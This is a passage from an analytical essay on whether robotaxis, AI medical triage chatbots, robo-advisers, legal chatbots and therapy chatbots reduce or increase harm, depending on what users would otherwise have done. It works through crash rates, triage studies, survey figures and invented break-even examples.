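The case is weaker for minor crashes. The Denver mix would still reduce police-reportable crashes, but the seven-area mix would increase them. In San Francisco, where the insurance institute found a reduction of only 35 percent, Waymo's rate per occupied mile would be 0.65 / 0.56, or 1.16 times that of a private car. Replacing private car trips there would therefore increase these crashes, although replacing Uber trips could still reduce them. These crash figures are the least certain, and they matter least because most such crashes damage only property.

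The break-even share for deaths can't be calculated because nobody knows Waymo's death rate. This gap matters because buses have their greatest safety advantage in deaths. If Waymo cut deaths only as much as it cuts injury crashes, about 31 percent of its passenger miles would have to replace car travel for deaths to break even.

All these shares are approximate, because the table combines two kinds of rate. Waymo's figures count vehicles in injury crashes per mile driven, while transit figures usually count injured people per passenger mile. A bus crash that injures ten passengers counts once by Waymo's method and ten times by the transit method. A casualty rate for bus passengers also leaves out anyone the bus hits. Waymo considers a count of injured people less suitable for comparing fleets, partly because federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. That is a fair reason,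 but Waymo's choice means nobody can compare robotaxis and buses on the same scale.

When one passenger leaves a bus for a robotaxi, the bus still runs and endangers pedestrians as much as before. The switch removes only that passenger's own risk, which is smaller than an equal share of all the harm the bus causes. Even a perfectly measured average for buses would therefore overstate the harm removed. When only a few passengers switch, the lower transit value is more suitable, and the break-even share is nearer the top of the range.

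The kind of road also matters. On the European figures given earlier, a motorway kilometer is about a quarter as deadly as one on other roads. If a robotaxi crosses town on surface streets, where its harm is 0.32 times a car's, it may be no safer than the freeway drive it replaces. Waymo now uses freeways too, so this problem should shrink, but its crash comparison with human drivers still covers only surface streets.

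### Whether more driving could cancel the gain

In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, David Zipper (2026) argues against assuming that robotaxis will reduce road deaths. He considers the crash evidence inconclusive. Even if each trip were safer, he says, people would take more and longer trips because they could relax or do other things on the way, and the cars would drive many miles empty. If driverless cars had 20 percent fewer crashes per mile but total driving grew by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Drawing passengers from transit would make the result worse. For the same reason, Koopman prefers to measure deaths per capita rather than per mile.

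Kelsey Piper replied to Zipper in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument. She objects that Zipper treats all robotaxis as one product when the decision most cities face is whether to admit Waymo. She considers Waymo's injury and airbag figures large and consistent enough to settle the question of safety per mile.

They disagree most sharply about deaths. When Zipper wrote, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and its cars had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they seem to have caused. Simple division gives one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which makes Waymo look worse than the average American driver, at about one road death per 80 million miles.

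Piper points out that the two numbers measure different things. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, a per-vehicle count of fatal crashes counts that death twice, once for each car, while the national figure counts it once. By her calculation, a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so Waymo has a slightly better record. Koopman instead divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths over the 127 million miles.

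Piper is right about the units, but neither method can establish Waymo's death rate from two crashes. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles, more than seven times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. On injuries, Piper's position is now the stronger one, because the insurance institute's study has since found nearly the same reduction as Waymo did.

In a footnote, Piper calls the worry that robotaxis will draw passengers off trains "perfectly valid" but says it belongs in a different article, since much less is known about it than about crashes. Setting it aside makes sense when asking how well the car drives, but a city that wants fewer injuries has to combine the car's crash record with the effect of passengers switching from trains. One reader objects in the comments that Waymo is a service, so its effect on safety depends on whether it gets people out of their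 own cars, out of Ubers or off the bus.

In response to the point about extra driving, Waymo says its cars prevent more than 80 percent of injury crashes, so they could cause a net increase in those crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80 percent, which it thinks is unrealistic. That conclusion may well be right for a service that mostly replaces cars, but 80 percent is the wrong threshold in most cases.

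Suppose that driverless cars replace a share *f* of all human driving, and that each of their miles has *a* times the harm of a human one. The replacement saves f × (1 − a). Each extra driverless mile costs *a*. The growth in total driving that would cancel the saving is therefore:

Break-even growth = f × (1 − a) / a

With an 80 percent reduction, *a* is 0.2. If driverless cars replaced all human driving and also drove all the extra miles, total driving would have to grow by more than 400 percent before total harm rose. At Waymo's latest figure of 82 percent, the limit is about 460 percent. In Zipper's example, *a* is 0.8, so the limit is only 25 percent, slightly below the 30 percent growth he assumes.

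| What robotaxis replace | Who drives the extra miles | Break-even growth in total driving |
|---|---|---|
| All human driving | Robotaxis | 400% |
| All human driving | People | 80% |
| 20% of human driving | Robotaxis | 80% |
| 1% of human driving | Robotaxis | 4% |
| No driving, only rail trips | Robotaxis | 0% |

Waymo's 80 percent appears in two rows. One describes a case that is hard to imagine, in which robotaxis replace every existing trip but humans drive all the new ones. In the other, robotaxis happen to replace exactly a fifth of all driving. The threshold is far lower for a small fleet, because it can prevent only the harm from the few miles it replaces.

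The figure does fit if the comparison is with Waymo's own miles instead of all driving. Of every 100 miles its cars drive, up to 80 can be additional without raising total harm, as long as the other 20 replace human driving. Empty miles account for 44 of those 80. About 20 of the 56 miles with a passenger, or 36 percent, must therefore replace human driving. With the more exact reduction of 82 percent, the required share is 32 percent, as before.

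Passengers who would have taken the train give up no driving, so moving them to robotaxis prevents no road harm, and every mile the robotaxi drives for them is extra. Neither the 80 nor the 400 percent applies to them. A fleet that drew all its passengers from rail would raise road harm from its first trip, even if it added little to the city's traffic.

The forecasts of total driving suggest that Zipper's mechanism will not reverse Waymo's gain by itself. If all cars were driverless and total driving rose by 5.95 percent, the cars would need to be only about 6 percent safer per mile than human drivers to keep total harm from rising. Waymo cites other studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total driving, whereas Naz and Mattingly found an average increase of 5.3 percent. The difference hardly matters at Waymo's crash rate, but it could determine whether total harm falls if a rival's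 cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

### Transit cuts and transit rewards

If robotaxis take enough passengers from transit to cause service cuts, some remaining passengers may buy cars. The Streetsblog article *Study*, on work by Naz and Mattingly, lists bankrupt transit agencies among the possible results of cheap driverless travel. This is a forecast, since robotaxi fleets are still too small for anyone to have traced a service cut to them.

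Such cuts could do more harm than the original switch. With transit at 0.05 and Waymo at 0.32, a passenger who moves from the bus to a robotaxi adds 0.27 units of harm per trip, while one who moves to a private car adds 0.95. If 100 passengers switched to robotaxis and the resulting cuts pushed another 28 into driving, the total increase would roughly double. Fewer buses would also mean fewer bus crashes, which would offset a little of this.

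Robotaxis could also bring passengers to transit. In a survey reported in Waymo's *Clean rides, clear benefits* (2024), 36 percent of the company's San Francisco riders said they had used the service to reach trains, buses or similar transport. This figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so the share of trips is likely to be much smaller. In the Shanghai records described earlier, 9.2 percent of ride-hailing trips started or ended at a station.

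Waymo has offered small rewards for rides to transit stations. In the fall of 2024, passengers in San Francisco who rode to certain stations got a $3 credit toward future rides. They did not have to prove that they then took a train, according to GovTech's *Where is Waymo giving a $3 credit to riders*. Waymo (2025) announced a two-month version in Los Angeles, with eight stations and a credit that passengers had to use within 60 days.

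Whether a reward like this reduces harm depends on how the passenger used to reach the station, or whether they went there at all. A ten-mile commute by private car causes 10 units of harm. Travelling two miles by robotaxi and eight by train causes 2 × 0.32 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.04 units, so a commuter who stops driving reduces harm by 8.96 units. A commuter who used to take the bus to the same train goes from 0.5 units to 1.04, an increase of 0.54. The reduction from one former driver therefore offsets the increase from about 17 former bus passengers.

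That is a favorable exchange, but the credit is a weak way to achieve it. Everyone who rides to the station gets the credit, including people who used to walk there, and riders can spend it on a later Waymo trip that replaces a bus trip. A discount on the train fare would at least subsidize the safest part of the journey. Waymo could also ask passengers who claimed the credit how they used to make the trip, which would supply some of the missing evidence on displacement.

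## AI medical triage and what patients would otherwise have done

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Hospitals and nurse lines do this formally. People with a new symptom do a rough version at home when they choose between the emergency department, an appointment and waiting. Many now ask a chatbot. Without one, they might have called a doctor or a nurse line, searched the web, asked a relative or waited to see whether the symptom went away.

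Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, which can delay treatment. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than a case needs, which wastes the patient's time and money and can also harm other patients waiting for the same doctors.

### One chatbot in two towns

A harmful miss here means a serious illness that is treated too late. The table gives invented rates of harmful misses for three alternatives to a chatbot, and the share of the chatbot's users in two towns who would have chosen each one. The chatbot leads to 30 harmful misses per 1,000 users in both towns.

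| | Harmful misses per 1,000 users | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse line | 10 | 20% | 70% |
| Web search | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| Waiting | 60 | 30% | 10% |
| Displaced harm per 1,000 users | – | 40 | 21 |
| Change with the chatbot | – | 10 fewer | 9 more |

The chatbot helps in the first town because most of its users would otherwise have searched or waited. In the second town, it mainly replaces calls to nurses, who would have given better advice. Suppose that users who would not have called a nurse split between searching and waiting as they do in the first town. Without the chatbot, they would average 47.5 misses per 1,000. The chatbot then lowers total harm if fewer than about 47 percent of its users would have called the nurse line.

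The nurse line's low miss rate applies only to callers who get through. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson report in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (2026) that people make 20.6 million calls a year to NHS 111, England's phone line for urgent medical problems, and abandon nearly 18 percent before reaching an adviser. If 18 percent of callers in the example gave up and waited, the nurse line's rate across all callers would be 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 60, or 19 misses per 1,000. Displaced harm in the second town would rise from 21 to about 27, and the chatbot would add 3 misses instead of 9.

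Nobody has measured all these rates for a real chatbot. The best evidence on any two of them comes from comparing a chatbot with a web search.

### A randomized comparison with web search

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help ordinary people decide what care they need in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

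Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses in each of the four groups.

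Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

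Much of what the models knew did not reach users' final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. It advised the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

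These chatbots made little difference to the choice of care for people who would otherwise have searched the web. In the invented example, the chatbot would then have 40 misses per 1,000, the same as search. It would no longer reduce harm in the first town and would add 19 misses per 1,000 users in the second. This is only an analogy, because the trial counted wrong choices in both directions and did not estimate the harm they would cause. In every group, though, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

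The trial by Bean and colleagues does not fully support the conclusion on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, the decision that matters most for safety. The control group included both people who searched and people who relied on what they knew, so the trial did not test unaided judgment separately.

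The participants were not ill and used models from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and their questions may be better, but higher test scores would not prove that users benefit. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57 percent of the time, and their results in each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people. A developer therefore can't learn how the public will fare from conversations between two models.

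### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case came in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. Three physicians had set the correct advice for the cases on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

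The system under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 percent). It over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to clearly nonurgent cases (65 percent), mostly by recommending a scheduled doctor's visit. It sent none of the nonurgent patients to the emergency department.

The 52 percent figure comes from only two illnesses. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It did not under-triage in any of the 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Across all six illnesses, the rate would be 17 percent. The system seems to triage emergencies with textbook symptoms correctly but under-triage those that are still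 developing.

The system over-triaged 34 percent of nonurgent cases that included test results or examination findings. The rate was 95 percent for nonurgent cases with only symptoms and medical history, which is all most people have at home.

Reassurance from a friend or relative also affected the advice. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of care, the recommended level changed in 13 percent of responses with such reassurance, compared with 3 percent without it. A patient may pass on a relative's opinion when asking a chatbot, so asking a relative and asking a chatbot are not always separate alternatives.

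Ramaswamy and colleagues make a good case for testing such systems on emergencies before release. But their test cannot establish whether ChatGPT Health raises or lowers total harm, because nobody gave the same cases to a nurse line or to people searching the web. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses matched the physicians' assessment of children's urgency in 53 percent of cases, while ChatGPT 4o matched it in 76 percent and Grok 3 in 47 percent. Those were different patients in a different setting, so the figures cannot show how the alternatives would have handled Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, but they are a reason not to assume that human triage is always right.

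Even a wrong answer can help some patients. All 33 under-triaged responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That advice endangers a person with severe asthma who was about to leave for the hospital, because it delays their care, but it may help one who had planned to wait until next week by getting them care sooner. The test scores both cases as the same error.

The researchers also chose the cases to cover the full range of urgency, not to be a random sample of what people ask, so the error rates do not translate into errors per 1,000 users. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would fare no better, since they describe their symptoms less completely. The trial with web search supports this argument. But a chatbot can normally ask for missing details,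 and the researchers instructed it to choose a level without doing so.

### Newer models and other ways of testing them

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one basic version of each case and varied how the question was written and how the model had to answer.

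On the four clear emergency cases, the models under-triaged the patient in 17 percent of responses with the original prompt, which asked for a single letter. The rate was 50 percent when the cases were rewritten in a patient's words and the models answered in ordinary prose, and 21 percent when they answered the same rewritten cases with a single letter. In every prose error, the model recommended being seen the same day, which the scorers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In about 60 percent of the prose answers, the models also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient should check or report.

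These differences make a single under-triage rate hard to interpret. Telling a patient to go to hospital if the inhaler does not work within the hour is better advice than the letter C conveys, provided the patient checks and then goes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health themselves, so their result does not clear it, but the result does make the 52 percent figure a poor estimate for chatbots in general.

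In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked newer models 150 questions about breathing problems through the models' public websites. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers report in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. They asked every question twice, in separate conversations. The clinical quality of the answers was consistent for 94 percent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 85 percent with Grok 4.1, so the advice a patient gets depends partly on chance.

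A model's confidence rating offers little protection against these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, and in all 23 the chatbot rated its confidence as high. The messages had a median length of 564 words, probably more detail than most people in distress would type.

There is much less evidence from real patients. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, included only four studies, all of which tested older systems that follow fixed rules rather than language models.

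### What over-triage costs other patients

A developer can nearly always reduce under-triage by accepting more over-triage. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, treat triage as a decision with two kinds of cost. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has an emergency, and let a missed emergency be *R* times as costly as a needless trip to the emergency department. Sending the patient there is worthwhile when p × R is greater than 1 − p, or:

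p > 1 / (1 + R)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed emergency is 5 times as harmful as the other error, the threshold falls to about 17 percent, and at 10 times it falls to 9 percent.

Two systems can therefore give the same estimate of how ill a patient is and still give different advice. Yamin and colleagues asked several models to estimate the probability of an emergency in the ChatGPT Health cases and, separately, to make a recommendation. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 identified 94 to 100 percent of the clear emergencies but sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had identified 48 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 10 percent.

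The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health at the time, that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless visit. It caught about 50 percent more emergencies, with no increase in false alarms. The researchers could not reproduce the commercial product exactly, so its behavior may have had other causes. But the result suggests that many of its misses came from an unstated weighting against needless visits, and only some from a failure to recognize illness. ChatGPT Health's own answers fit that explanation. When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, it recommended the later visit 73 percent of the time.

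False alarms can outnumber real emergencies because most people who ask about a symptom do not have an emergency. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users do. At false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent, a chatbot would send between 114 and 266 of the other 950 to the emergency department, or about two to five false alarms for every real emergency. The rate among real users might well be lower, since their complaints are probably milder than the written cases.

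A test with too many emergencies can hide a tendency to send people to hospital unnecessarily. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models gave the right advice 89 percent of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that told everyone to go to hospital would have scored 50 percent and missed nobody who was seriously ill.

When an emergency department is full, a patient who does not need to be there can delay treatment for one who does. The total has to include that harm, even though the delayed patient never used the chatbot. In the first invented town, the chatbot prevented 10 harmful misses per 1,000 users. Suppose those 1,000 users also make 100 more needless emergency visits than they would have made with the alternatives, and every 20 such visits lead to one harmful delay for another patient. The delays add 5 cases of harm,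 which halves the gain. With 200 extra visits, the gain disappears. In a hospital with spare capacity, the same visits might cost money but harm almost no one.

A chatbot's effect on hospital crowding depends on how many visits it prompts compared with what patients would otherwise have done. A worried person may also go to hospital needlessly after a web search, or because a cautious nurse sends them. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that people using chatbots judged their cases more urgent than the control group did. A good chatbot could reduce crowding by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

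### What users say they would have done

Surveys show how people use chatbots alongside other care, but most do not directly ask what users would have done without one. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), an article on the Gallup survey described earlier, reports that 14 percent of recent users had skipped a healthcare visit in the previous 30 days because of what the AI told them. This is probably the closest available measure of how often AI replaces professional care.

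It is much lower than the share who do not follow up with a professional, which was 42 percent for physical health in the KFF poll mentioned earlier. For mental health, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports 58 percent. The two surveys cover different periods and groups, but a gap is expected because some people who do not follow up would have stayed home anyway. Low follow-up is not unique to AI. Fierce Healthcare cites another KFF poll in which 64 percent of people who used social media for health information said they often did not follow up.

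A skipped visit may do no harm, and chatbots can also lead people to see a doctor when they otherwise would not have. In the Gallup survey, 22 percent of users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 19 percent said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Eleven percent said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. These are users' own judgments, and patients may not yet know that a chatbot missed a problem.

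Many uses of medical chatbots are not triage. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. But 22 percent used them to learn more about a diagnosis a doctor had already given, and 20 percent used them to understand lab results. In the last two cases, the patient has usually already had the visit or test, so the chatbot replaces a follow-up question or a web search, if anything.

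Time and money also affect the alternatives. About 4 in 10 users in the Gallup survey wanted help outside business hours, and about 3 in 10 did not want to pay for a visit, according to PBS. At two in the morning, when ordinary appointments are unavailable, the alternatives may be a nurse line, the emergency department or waiting until morning.

What patients would otherwise have done also differs between groups. KFF found that 32 percent of users with incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of care as a major reason for using AI, and 38 percent of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. Richer users are more likely to have a doctor they could call instead. The same chatbot could reduce harm among people who cannot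 get care and increase it among people who can, and the second group currently uses chatbots more.

### NHS 111 online and telehealth

Health services put triage online before chatbots became common. England's NHS 111 online, launched in 2017, asks users about their symptoms and then directs them to a service. It uses fixed rules and runs on the same kind of decision software as the phone line. The NHS hoped it would reduce calls.

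*Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021) evaluates the online service's effect on the phone line and on urgent care as a whole. *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111* (Simpson, Jacques and Nicholl, 2022) uses phone and online contacts from 18 areas of England. It relates the growth of online use in each area to changes in calls over time, then averages the results across areas. If online contacts replace calls, calls should fall as online use grows. The method can detect this replacement, but users who would otherwise have searched the web or stayed in bed don't appear in call records.

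It matters which of these users the website attracts, because it advises few people to care for themselves. In April 2024, people completed 661,987 online sessions. According to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, about 10 percent ended with an ambulance, 11 percent with emergency treatment, 43 percent with primary care and 8 percent with advice on self-care. The phone line had a broadly similar pattern in September 2018. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that 13 percent of calls led to an ambulance, 10 percent to the emergency department and 59 percent to primary care, while 14 percent needed no other service.

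The dates and the users differ, so these figures cannot be used to tell which service is more cautious. A person who would have phoned anyway probably gets similar advice online and adds little to demand. If the person would otherwise have waited at home, the website will usually recommend that they use some other service. Following that advice may get a sick person the care they need, or it may take an appointment that someone else needed more.

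Researchers disagree even about the phone line's effect on demand. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* cites some studies suggesting that the line increased the use of some urgent services and others suggesting that it prevented many unnecessary emergency visits.

The clearest estimate of substitution in remote care comes from American telehealth, in which patients consult a doctor by phone or video. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2017) used insurance claims for more than 300,000 patients from 2011 to 2013 to study acute respiratory illnesses such as coughs and sore throats. Only 12 percent of telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider, and the other 88 percent were additional visits. Each virtual visit may have been cheaper than an office visit, but annual spending on these illnesses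 rose by $45 per telehealth user.

Some of the new users may have had an illness that needed treatment, so new use is not necessarily wasted care. The 12 percent figure also doesn't apply everywhere. *The current state of telehealth evidence* (2018) cites recent estimates that telehealth replaced in-person care 12 to 85 percent of the time.

That range is wide enough to reverse the result for the invented chatbot. Suppose that all professional care has the nurse line's 10 misses per 1,000, and that the remaining users search or wait as in the first town. If 12 percent of the chatbot's users would otherwise have had professional care, displaced harm is about 43 misses per 1,000 users, and the chatbot prevents 13. If 85 percent would have had it, displaced harm is about 16, and the chatbot adds 14. Telehealth figures also may not apply to chatbots, which may attract different people because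 they are often free, while a telehealth visit costs money.

### Assisting a clinician or replacing the visit

Much of this uncertainty goes away when the AI helps a clinician instead of advising the patient directly. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total, at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

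These patients had already come to the clinic and saw a clinician with or without the tool. The right comparison is therefore the same kind of visit without the tool, which the study measured directly. Displacement could matter later if a better clinic attracted patients from elsewhere, or if clinicians came to rely on the tool and checked their own work less carefully. Assistance also does not always improve care. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using language models diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without them, and worse than the models alone.

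In Utah, by contrast, AI can take the place of a doctor's visit for certain prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products. A physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

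The short list limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, and the reviews should show how often the AI makes mistakes, but neither measures what patients lose by skipping the visit. A doctor who renews a blood-pressure drug may also take the patient's blood pressure and find that the dose is too low. If the AI replaces that appointment, its renewal can pass review even though the dose is too low. But a patient who could not get an appointment might otherwise have run out of the drug, and for that patient even a renewal without an examination could prevent serious harm.

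## Automated advice and emotional support

People also ask AI systems about money, legal disputes and personal troubles. Without the AI, they might have asked a professional, a friend, an online forum or nobody. These alternatives are easiest to study for robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage investments, because financial firms know which investments their clients held before signing up.

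### Who gains from a robo-adviser

A brokerage firm in India offered its clients a free program that calculated a better-balanced portfolio from the stocks they already owned and up to 15 others. Clients could make all the recommended trades with one click. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) found that clients who had held fewer than five stocks ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns. Clients who had held more than ten traded more and paid more in trading fees, but their average returns stayed the same. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes such as buying stocks because they had just gone up.

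People who try such a program may already be changing how they invest. To address this, the study looked at days when the firm's human advisers phoned clients to promote the program. It compared clients who answered and used the program during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results held. The comparison leaves out clients who answered but declined, so some self-selection remains.

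Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied more than 55,000 Americans who had managed their own investments and joined Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service between 2015 and 2017. The service combines an algorithm with access to human advisers. After investors joined, the average share of their money in index funds, which track a whole market cheaply, rose from 46 to 81 percent. The investors' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, rose by 16.1 percent, mainly because risk fell.

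The clients who gained most had owned few stocks, foreign funds or index funds. They were the most likely to join and the least likely to quit, so the service attracted the people it could help. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020.

The service also charges 0.30 percent a year for advice, while average fund charges fell from 0.23 to 0.10 percent. On the median portfolio of about $408,000, the client pays about $1,220 for advice and saves about $530 in fund charges. Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients also save six hours a year, worth roughly $450. The better portfolio therefore has to be worth at least another $240 a year to cover the fee. It probably is for someone who held a few risky stocks, but probably not for someone who already held cheap index funds.

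Neither comparison shows how leaving a human adviser affects people. The effect is less obvious than it would be for a patient who stops calling a nurse. D'Acunto and colleagues cite evidence that human advisers have their own biases, and note that advisers may earn more by selling products that don't suit the client.

A general chatbot may also have different effects from these programs. Vanguard's service makes the trades itself, which Rossi and Utkus consider crucial. They cite a German experiment in which very few households followed the unbiased advice they received. A chatbot that explains index funds but leaves the trading to the user might do much less for a badly diversified investor. It could still encourage a confident investor to trade too often.

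### Legal help without a lawyer

Doing nothing can be the worst choice in a legal dispute. For example, a tenant who ignores an eviction claim may lose by default, so even a clumsy reply written with a chatbot could let them keep their home.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of tenants facing eviction are evicted if they do nothing, 60 percent if they rely on a chatbot, and 30 percent if they have a lawyer. The chatbot prevents 30 evictions for every 100 users who would have done nothing, and causes 30 for every 100 who would have had a lawyer. It therefore reduces evictions only if more than half of its users would have done nothing.

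A study that compared tenants who used AI with all other tenants without lawyers would probably make the AI look too good, because people who look for help are also more likely to reply on time and turn up in court. Researchers could avoid this bias by offering the tool to a random half of tenants without lawyers and counting missed deadlines and evictions. They would still need to find out whether the tool draws other tenants away from legal aid.

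### What the Therabot trial compared

Researchers at Dartmouth College built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms, then randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly among the people who used Therabot, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

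Because assignment was random, the trial is good evidence that being offered Therabot is better than being told to wait. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the conversations. Regular prompts and the feeling of being in treatment may help too. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help, and so do worse than people who never joined a trial.

Participants reported that they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so participants were comparing Therabot with therapy they remembered or imagined.

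A trial that compares a chatbot only with a waiting list can estimate how much better users do than if they had waited, but not how much worse they do than if they had seen a therapist. In an invented example, a symptom score falls over two months by 2 points for people who wait, 7 for people who use a chatbot and 9 for people who see a therapist. With the chatbot, someone who would have waited improves by 5 points more, and someone who would have seen a therapist improves by 2 points less. The chatbot therefore does more good than harm if more than 2 in 7 of its users, or 29 percent, would have waited. If therapy lowered the score by 17 points instead of 9, the threshold would be 67 percent.

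Adding a third group that received therapy, or even a good self-help course, would let researchers compare the AI system with that help. They would still need to know how many real users would otherwise have had such help, which the KFF figures on follow-up with professionals do not show.

### Loneliness and heavy use

For a lonely person, the alternative to a chatbot is often a friend or relative. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

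The clearest randomized result is that people used the text chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

Fang and colleagues also report that among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, voice users ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own, but less dependent. All these differences were small, roughly 0.1 points or less on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

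Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot also weakens the benefit of randomization, because it means comparing different kinds of people. Voice led people to talk for longer, so someone who spent six minutes a day with the text chatbot was unusually keen, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average.

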